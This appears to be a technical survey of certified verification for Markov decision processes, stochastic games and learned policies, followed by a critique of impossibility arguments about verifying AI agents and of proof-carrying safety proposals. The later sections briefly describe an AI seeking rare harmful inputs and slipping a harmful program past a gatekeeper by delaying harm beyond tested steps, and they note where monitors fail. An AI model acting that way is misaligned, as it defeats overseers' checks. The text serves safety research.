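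Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2023) presented an early verified solver in *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*. They proved several algorithms correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, and fixed a mistake in a textbook proof. Their solver can calculate with exact fractions, but these get longer with every round of updates, so they let an ordinary program do almost all the rounds in floating-point arithmetic and used the verified solver only for the last one. With a discount factor of 0.95, if an exact update changes every value by less than 0.0013, the strategy that picks the actions that look best under those values is within 0.05 of optimal. On eight elevator problems from a 2018 planning competition, exact value iteration solved two within four hours on its own, and six when it started from the unverified program's values.

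### Ranking functions

That test relies on the discount. Without discounting, as in simple stochastic games, a false lower bound can satisfy the Bellman inequalities if play can loop forever. Suppose a player in state a can either wait there or flip a fair coin that leads to a goal or a dead end. The best probability of reaching the goal is 1/2, but a lower bound of 1 also satisfies the inequalities, because waiting leaves it unchanged.

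Upper bounds don't have this problem. If we start with 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else and update repeatedly, we get the best chance of reaching the goal within one step, two steps, and so on. These numbers never exceed a vector that satisfies the upper-bound inequalities, so their limit, which is the true value, can't exceed it either.

Chatterjee and colleagues repair the lower bounds by adding a ranking function, which assigns each state a whole number or infinity. An action supports the claimed bound at a state if the average bound over the next states is at least as high. The goal has rank 0, and every other state with a bound above zero must have a finite rank and a supporting action that can lead to a state of lower rank. In the example, only waiting supports a bound of 1, and it leads back to state a, which cannot have a lower rank than itself. The coin flip supports a bound of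 1/2 and can lead to the goal, so state a can have rank 1.

To see why this works, suppose some bounds are too high, and consider the states where the bound exceeds the true value by the most. From such a state, a supporting action can lead only to states with the same excess, because otherwise the average would be too low. One of those states has a lower rank. Repeating the argument eventually reaches the goal, where the bound cannot be too high, so none of the bounds can be too high.

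If the claim is about the lowest probability any strategy could produce, every action must be able to lower the rank. Similar certificates exist for expected rewards. Each bound needs one value and at most one rank per state. The certificate need not list a strategy, because the checker can work out which actions support the values from the values themselves.

Chatterjee and colleagues added certificates to Storm, a model checker (a program that tests whether a model has a stated property). One version uses exact arithmetic, while another uses floating-point numbers to raise a lower bound and reduce an upper bound until they nearly meet. At first, rounding made many of the floating-point version's certificates invalid. The best version therefore always rounds in the safe direction and mixes 5% of each old value into the new one, which leaves a small margin in the inequalities.

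With a limit of 15 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory, these two methods together certified 396 of 447 benchmark instances. The exact method typically took up to twice as long to produce a certificate as to solve the problem without one, and the floating-point method took 1.5 to 4 times as long. Models with up to 100,000 states usually took less than a minute, while those with more than ten million usually ran out of time. A separate checker, proved correct in Isabelle/HOL, took a few seconds for models with up to about 100,000 states and usually less than 30 seconds for those with up to a million, with much of that time spent reading the files.

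The checks also exposed bugs in the new code for Storm. The correctness proof does not cover the programs that expand a model's description into a list of states and read the files, so an error in those programs could produce a valid certificate for the wrong model.

### Several objectives and sets of strategies

Many systems must meet several requirements at once. For example, a server might have to answer every request with probability above 0.9 and fail with probability below 0.01. Baier, Chau and colleagues developed certificates both for claims that some strategy meets all the requirements and for claims that none does (*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, 2025).

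Suppose, for example, that one action leads to goal A, another leads to goal B, and the player can choose only once. Choosing by coin toss reaches each goal with probability 0.5. No strategy can reach each with probability 0.6, because the two probabilities would add up to 1.2, and no strategy has a total above 1. Bellman inequalities can certify this bound because the total is a single objective. Other problems may need a weighted total.

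For requirements about infinite runs, the method finds sets of states in which the player can stay forever and determines which combinations of requirements the player can meet there. It then replaces each set with a single state that has an exit for each such combination, leaving only questions about reaching goals. The certificates cover all these steps. The number of possible combinations doubles with each added requirement and reaches 1,024 for ten, so the method suits short lists. The method can also extract a small part of the model that meets the requirements on its own, which is easier for a person to inspect.

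*Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games*, by Baier, Cauquil and colleagues (2026), certifies a whole set of strategies in a game with an opponent. In its main example, a robot starts at one of two places, chosen at random. From each, a safe path leads to a factory, and a risky path leaves the robot stuck half the time. The robot must succeed with probability at least 0.75.

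The certificate gives each state a number that bounds the probability of getting stuck from there. The number is 0.25 at both starting places, 0 at the factory and 1 where the robot is stuck. The robot may make any choice that does not raise this number on average. If it takes the risky path with probability p, the average is 0.5p, which stays within 0.25 for any p up to 0.5. The robot can choose p as it goes, for example to save time if the risky path is shorter, without recalculating the rest of its strategy. A certificate with 0 at both starting places would allow only the safe path. One with 0.5 at the first place and 0 at the second would let the robot always take the risk at the first and never at the second.

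The factory robot must maintain the machines again and again but enter a radiation area only finitely often. The numbers in the certificate cannot encode this requirement, so the certificate also lists actions that the robot must never take, may take only finitely often, or must keep taking. A strategy that follows both the numbers and the list succeeds with at least the stated probability, whatever the opponent does.

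The test models had between 257 and 34,645 states. Producing a certificate for objectives about infinite runs took up to 67 seconds, and the longest times were for a model with 30,003 states. These times exclude finding a winning strategy to start from, which the researchers did with a reinforcement-learning tool. That tool's own model checker and learning algorithm sometimes gave conflicting results, which is a good reason to want independent certificates.

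In another test, a robot shared a grid with a person, and the wear caused by each action changed randomly from step to step. A fixed strategy succeeded with a probability of at least about 0.86. The robot reduced wear by 40%, with the same guarantee, by choosing the least damaging action its certificate allowed. The simulated person moved at random, so the saving might change if the person behaved differently, but the guarantee would still hold.

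### Interactive certification

The certificates above grow with the number of states, which makes them impractical for many succinct models. The 2023 protocol of Couillard and colleagues avoids this by building on sum-check. Its prover uses binary decision diagrams. When a solver combines two diagrams, its intermediate steps already include the polynomials the prover needs. Their program, blic, counts the assignments that satisfy a formula, which may include the quantifiers "there is" and "for all". If the variables being counted are coin flips, the count gives a strategy's exact probability of success. In their experiments, the chance of accepting a wrong count was at most 10^(−10), and the prover and verifier exchanged about a tenth as much data as existing proof formats require.

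*iSMC* (Czerner, Esparza and Winslow, 2026) extended the method to model checking. To find every state from which a system can reach a goal, iSMC starts with the goal and keeps adding states that can lead to the current set in one step, until there are none left to add. The verifier receives a list of the operations on diagrams but not the diagrams, which may be exponentially larger.

The claim that nothing changed means two very large formulas are equivalent. The verifier picks a random point and asks for the value of each formula's polynomial there. As in sum-check, these values almost certainly differ if the formulas are not equivalent. The verifier then works back through the list, replacing each claim with claims about the inputs of that operation, until it reaches single variables, which it can check directly.

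Czerner and colleagues tested iSMC on 53 hardware benchmarks, chosen because iSMC could finish them within 15 minutes. Solving a problem and answering the verifier's queries took on average twice as long as only solving it. The verifier took at most 3.6 seconds and was on average 33 times faster than the prover. It would accept a false result with probability at most about one in four million.

The solver was 5.8 times slower on average than NuSMV, an established model checker without certificates, mainly because the protocol does not yet support a time-saving operation that NuSMV uses. The verifier's work grows with the length of the list, which is exponential in the worst case. For some benchmarks with many operations on small diagrams, the verifier took almost as long as the prover.

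To save memory, iSMC can also run the protocol in reverse order and discard each diagram once it is no longer needed. Together with other improvements, this reduced memory use about sixteenfold compared with the 2023 software. In reverse order, however, a prover that stored earlier questions could fit its polynomials to the verifier's random points, so the guarantee holds only if the prover keeps nothing between questions, as with the rewinding protocol. Czerner and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for software that may be faulty but is not designed to deceive.

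### Learned policies

A policy learned by reinforcement learning is usually a neural network. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reviews the tools for verifying such policies. Most of these tools check a single decision. For example, a tool might check whether any sensor reading within a given margin of error could make a robot move forward when an obstacle is directly ahead. The tools calculate bounds on the network's outputs for the whole range of readings, and split the range into smaller pieces if the bounds are too loose. This problem is NP-hard, and splitting can take exponential time.

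Small errors can add up over a long run, so proving that individual decisions are acceptable does not prove that the whole run is safe. Only three entries in the survey's comparison cover more than one step.

Other tools look for all the inputs that lead to an unsafe action. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. An approximate method called PREMAP found 90.8% of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds without including any safe inputs. A sampling method called RF-ProVe found 90.5% in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. On a harder task in which aircraft rejoin a formation, PREMAP found 78.7% in 656 seconds, and RF-ProVe found 90.1% in 66 seconds with an error of 0.3%. PREMAP and RF-ProVe are useful for finding faults, but a policy could still fail on the inputs they miss.

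To bound the risk over a whole run, a certificate can assign each state a number, as in the robot example. If the number is 1 at every unsafe state, never negative, and never rises on average, then a starting value of 0.01 proves that the system becomes unsafe with probability at most 1%. A continuous state space has too many states to list, so researchers train a second neural network to compute the numbers. They then have to prove that this network satisfies these conditions at every relevant point, which can be as hard as verifying the policy. Marzari and colleagues also describe recent variants that need less computation but guarantee safety only with high confidence.

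In 2025, Abate, Giacobbe and Roy showed how to extend such certificates to long-run objectives in stochastic systems, including those with continuous states. As Baier and colleagues explain, one certificate proves that the system stays in a chosen region with a given probability, and another proves that it almost surely meets the objective while it stays there. The factory robot's certificates are divided in the same way.

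### Comparison with worst-case theory

| Checker | Benchmarks | Form of the model | What the player sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified last round | 47 planning problems | List of states | The state |
| Fixed-point certificates | 447 MDP instances | List of states | The state |
| Strategy certificates | Six case studies | List of states | The state |
| iSMC | 53 hardware designs | Succinct, without probabilities | The state |
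| Tools for single decisions | Four control tasks | Network only, no environment | The current input |

Complexity classes predict these results only roughly. Solving MDPs with explicitly listed states is in P, but the fixed-point certificates usually became impractical above ten million states, about as many as 23 true-or-false variables can describe. Model checking from a succinct description is PSPACE-complete, yet iSMC solved all 53 of its selected benchmarks because their diagrams stayed manageable. Policy iteration takes exponentially many rounds on some specially built MDPs, but an exact version was among the best methods in tests by Chatterjee and colleagues. Most of the benchmarks come from engineering and planning, and few resemble the environments used in hardness proofs.

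None of the certificates in the table has been benchmarked on models with hidden states. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz name POMDPs as an important next step for verified solvers. Existing software could already certify what a strategy with little memory achieves. For example, a POMDP with 10,000 states and a strategy with 100 memory states form a Markov chain with a million state-memory pairs, a size that the verified checker for fixed-point certificates can usually handle in 30 seconds. An upper bound on what any strategy can achieve would need a different argument, such as one that lets the player see the state.

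Learned policies for hidden states usually use recurrent networks, which carry a list of numbers from one step to the next as memory. If a network has 64 such numbers and a checker rounds each to three levels, there are about 3 × 10^30 memory states. Most of them may never occur, but Marzari and colleagues explain in their survey that current methods have no good way to tell which ones can, and they list this as an open problem. A checker that allows too many will report failures that no real sequence of observations could cause. The problem gets harder when several agents each have their own memory.

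## Arguments about whether AI agents can be verified

Existing checkers handle models far smaller than the world in which an AI agent runs code, sends messages or drives a car. Several papers since 2025 argue that better tools cannot close this gap, because theorems about computation rule out verifying a capable AI system. Other researchers propose that an AI should deliver each plan with a proof that a simple program can check. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because most of the impossibility theorems concern a verifier that must recognise every safe system, while the proposal only needs one that recognises enough of them to be useful.

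### Perfect safety as a coNP-complete problem

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) models an AI system as a policy that maps each m-bit input to an output, and assumes that the system can evaluate any logical formula on its input. A policy is perfectly safe if no input leads to a harmful output. Yao proves that deciding whether a policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. The problem is in coNP because a single input that leads to a harmful output proves that a policy is unsafe. To show hardness, Yao takes a formula with m variables and a policy whose output is safe if the input makes the formula true and harmful otherwise. This policy is perfectly safe exactly when every assignment satisfies the formula, and deciding whether every assignment does so is coNP-complete.

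The proof is correct, but Yao's conclusion that nobody can verify advanced AI depends on two further claims. The first is that small error rates are as hard to verify as perfect safety. Yao measures error as the share of inputs with harmful outputs and proves hardness only for tolerances below 2^(−m), where m is the number of input bits. Tolerances that small allow no harmful inputs. Yao argues that the tolerance society would demand of powerful systems, about 10^(−9), falls in this range for any sufficiently complex system. But 2^(−m) shrinks as m grows and is already below 10^(−9) at 30 bits, so the proof doesn't cover that tolerance for inputs of 30 bits or more. For 50-bit inputs, a tolerance of 10^(−9) allows about a million harmful inputs. About 3 billion random tests without a failure would rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence, which would take 35 days at 1,000 tests per second.

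Yao has a better argument for insisting on perfect safety, and sampling does not answer it. A capable system with the wrong goals, or a person attacking a system, searches for the rare inputs that cause harm, so those inputs come up far more often in use than in random tests.

The second step goes from the hardest policies to those that developers would deploy. In Yao's model, harm depends only on the output. If a program can recognise harmful outputs, a developer can add a filter that replaces them with a harmless default. The combined system is then safe whatever formula the policy computes, and the proof takes one line. The theorem still applies to the original policy, because no efficient method can always tell whether the filter will ever act. In practice, an output may be harmless in one situation and harmful in another, so a filter would need a model of the environment.

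*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) uses Yao's result more cautiously, as evidence against a general procedure for certifying alignment, but accepts that some restricted systems may be easy to verify.

### Unverifiability and finite model theory

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) treats a generally intelligent system as a Turing machine and safety as a property of the function it computes. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary machine has such a property, unless all machines have it or none do.

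Real computers are finite, so Gumbau Mezquita adds Trakhtenbrot's theorem from finite model theory. It shows that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. A statement can describe a grid of times and memory cells whose entries follow a given program's rules and end in a halting state. A finite grid of this kind exists exactly when the program halts, so "no such grid exists" is true in every finite structure exactly when the program runs forever. No algorithm can confirm that a program runs forever for every program that does.

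Each finite structure in the paper represents a possible configuration of hardware and environment. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can decide whether a system is safe in one fixed configuration, although this is PSPACE-hard in the worst case. The paper concludes that no verifier can be sound (accept only safe systems), complete (accept every safe system) and tractable. This follows if P differs from PSPACE, but it does not imply that general systems cannot have certificates. Mathematicians prove many statements about all finite structures by induction, even though no algorithm can list every true one. For example, the filter added to Yao's policy works on computers of any size.

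A verifier could therefore give up completeness and reject some correct systems. Gumbau Mezquita argues against this by constructing systems that behave well on every input the verifier observes and badly elsewhere. However, this argument defines a bounded verifier as one that only observes behaviour on a finite set of inputs. A verifier that reads the code can establish that a program with no instruction for sending messages will never send one, whatever the input. Gumbau Mezquita also dismisses verifiers that reject some correct behaviour, on the grounds that they add no trust. But such a verifier is still useful if it never accepts an unsafe system, because accepting an unsafe system can cause harm, while rejecting a safe one only wastes it.

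Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a supervisor must be as powerful as the system it audits, and therefore needs a supervisor of its own, and so on without end. Interactive proofs such as sum-check are a counterexample when the computation has an explicit description, because they let a weak verifier check a far more powerful prover.

The paper's results on self-modification have the same gap. They show that no algorithm can decide for every system whether it will stay safe after its next change to itself, but a developer could build a system that installs only changes with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that such proofs can be quick to check, but objects that the system could not take safe actions whose proofs are too long.

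### Compliant cases that a fixed checker misses

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) represents a single interaction as a string x, which records an input, the system's output and the policy that the output must satisfy. The Kolmogorov complexity of x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan proves that, for all large enough n, a fixed sound proof system cannot prove any statement of the form "x complies with the policy and has complexity above n". If it could, a program could search through all proofs until it found such a statement, and then print x. This program would need only about log n bits to store n, plus a constant number of bits for the rest. For large n, that total is less than n, so the complexity of x could not be above n.

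Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant interaction above a given complexity. This does not follow, because the difficulty is in proving that an interaction is complex, not in proving that it complies. Suppose the policy forbids speeds above 30, the input is a camera image with a million random bits, and the output is a speed of 20. Comparing 20 with 30 proves that the interaction complies, even if nobody can prove that the image is complex. The same holds for any policy that a program can check for a single interaction, such as the minimum stopping distance that Hasan mentions. Hasan recommends that each output carry its own proof of compliance. This would not help if the conclusion were right, because some compliant outputs would have no proof that the checker accepts.

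Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves a version of the claim that does hold. In the paper's setup, an AI submits programs in a language that can express any computation, and a gatekeeper who can read the code decides which may run. A program must never perform a certain forbidden operation.

For any sound checker, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one. If the checker accepted such a certificate, it would be certifying an unsafe program, which a sound checker never does. The program therefore searches forever and never performs the operation, so it is safe, but the checker cannot certify it. The program is not much longer than the checker. For the four small checkers that Pérez-Acle tested, the extra code was 938 to 949 characters long.

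In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) extend this to agents in which a language model repeatedly calls programs on a computer. For every sound certification method, they construct an agent that only ever calls one harmless program but that the method cannot certify. If the agent's context, the values in it and the running times are all bounded, safety is decidable but PSPACE-complete. A checker that can only observe the agent's choices may have to test every possible context, and there are more than 10 billion of these if the context has room for ten decimal digits.

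Both theorems rule out a complete checker, even one with unlimited time. But the programs in the proofs do nothing useful, so a gatekeeper loses nothing by rejecting them. Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs and found that about 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for 128 steps exposed every violation among those whose safety he could determine. This is weak evidence about an AI trying to get a harmful program past the gatekeeper, since that program could cause harm only after step 128.

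### Plans that come with a proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes that a safety guarantee should have three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier. In the strictest version, the verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. Weaker versions prove an upper bound on the probability of failure.

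The strictest version implies rejecting every plan that lacks a valid certificate. If the checker is sound, it accepts no plan that violates the specification in the model. The AI does the hard work of finding the plan and the proof, while the checker can be a few hundred lines of code, which people can inspect instead of having to understand the AI or trust its intentions.

Software engineers already use this rule. Pérez-Acle gives the examples of proof-carrying code, in which each program comes with a proof of safety, and the eBPF verifier, which admits extensions to an operating system's kernel only if it can prove them safe. Suppose a gatekeeper must admit some programs, must refuse others, and may do either with the rest. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can do this if and only if some decidable set contains every program it must admit and none that it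 must refuse.

A rule requiring an AI to prove its plans safe could still work even if verification is hard in the worst case, because the AI chooses which plans to submit. If it cannot prove one plan safe, it can look for another, and the checker only has to evaluate the plan it receives.

Suppose a plan for one round of the tiger problem needs a proof that the player opens the tiger's door with probability at most 1%. Waiting for a lead of two fails because the player opens the tiger's door about 3% of the time. Waiting for a lead of three reduces this to about 0.5%, which a checker can confirm by solving a few linear equations.

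### What the rule costs

The number of good plans the rule discards depends on the certificates. Pérez-Acle measured this for small finite models, using very simple tests such as whether the forbidden operation appears anywhere. These tests accepted 71.9% of the three-state models that satisfied the safety rule, but only 47.3% of the five-state models. For a rule against leaking a secret, the share fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. An exact algorithm could classify all of these models, so the losses come from the crude tests. The rule would accept more good plans with more detailed certificates, but these take more work to produce.

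Automated theorem proving could reduce that work, as *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* anticipated. AI systems have since produced long computer-checked proofs, including the one for Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm.

Better proof search cannot remove every drawback of requiring an AI to be verified. In some games against nature, a player can always win, but probably no small, fast controller wins even half the time. An AI that had to submit its controller in advance would therefore probably win these games less than half the time. It could instead prove each move correct interactively, but this could take exponential time.

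The specification can also be too strict. If it requires that the player never open the tiger's door, only plans that never open any door satisfy it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* discusses specifications that are sufficient for safety but not necessary, such as requiring that the AI have no incentive to influence the outside world. Such conditions may be easier to state than a full definition of harm, but they exclude many useful plans.

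Rejecting a plan is safe only if the alternative is safe. A self-driving car, for example, cannot safely switch off its controller on a motorway. The proposal therefore includes a backup system that can bring the car to a safe state, and this system needs its own guarantee.

Franco and Gershenson add that individually safe agents can be unsafe together. A certificate for one agent therefore has to cover what the others might do. If the others can see things that this agent cannot, the problem becomes a partially observable game.

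### Dependence on a world model

A proof about a plan is only as reliable as the model it refers to. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the speaker objects that the proposal just shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches reality closely enough. The speaker would rather work out directly what could go wrong. Franco and Gershenson similarly argue that specifications help only if someone can say what the danger is.

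The impossibility papers make comparable assumptions. Yao's policies have no environment, Hasan assumes a definition of compliance, and Pérez-Acle's forbidden operation is a fixed instruction, which he notes is not a model of harm. Their theorems would hold even if everyone agreed on a perfect description of the world, and provide no way to tell whether a description is accurate.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* offers several replies. One is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit, so that outsiders can challenge them. Another is that an AI must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably to be a serious danger, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This second reply suggests that the AI could have an accurate model, but not that people could understand and audit it, and the paper acknowledges a possible trade-off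 between accuracy and interpretability.

The proof can also account for uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.0001, this bound is about 99% for 100 steps and 90% for 1,000 steps. Justifying ε is difficult because an AI that compares many plans will tend to favour those whose value the model overestimates, so an error rate measured on ordinary plans may be too low for the plan it selects.

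Because people's behaviour is hard to predict, the paper suggests that the model list a set of possible behaviours and that the proof cover all of them. This treats people as opponents in a stochastic game, so the guarantee holds whatever they do within the set, but it is usually weaker. In the tiger problem, for example, if the accuracy of the player's hearing could be anything from 80% to 90% at each step, a proof can guarantee only about 3.5 for waiting for a lead of three, instead of 5.2.

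Another safeguard is to monitor the system while it runs and switch to the backup if the model appears to be wrong. In the tiger problem, two successive sounds agree 74.5% of the time if hearing is 85% accurate, but only 54.5% of the time at 65% accuracy. A monitor could usually distinguish the two accuracies after 100 pairs of sounds, before the player opens any door, but it would not detect a second, silent tiger behind the other door.

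The paper also suggests approving a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) supports this time limit with two theorems about arbitrary agents, including ones that an attacker has altered. Safety over an unlimited run is undecidable, but a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can decide it over a fixed number of steps. The agent's owner can also prove the result to an auditor without revealing anything else about the agent.

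How much the objection matters depends on the task. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes an AI that translates programs from one language to another. The specification is that both versions behave the same and the new one lacks certain security flaws. The world model consists of the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Engineers can write most of this down precisely. Another example is an AI that designs interventions to stabilise the climate, where the world model would have to predict the effects of measures that nobody has tried on that scale.
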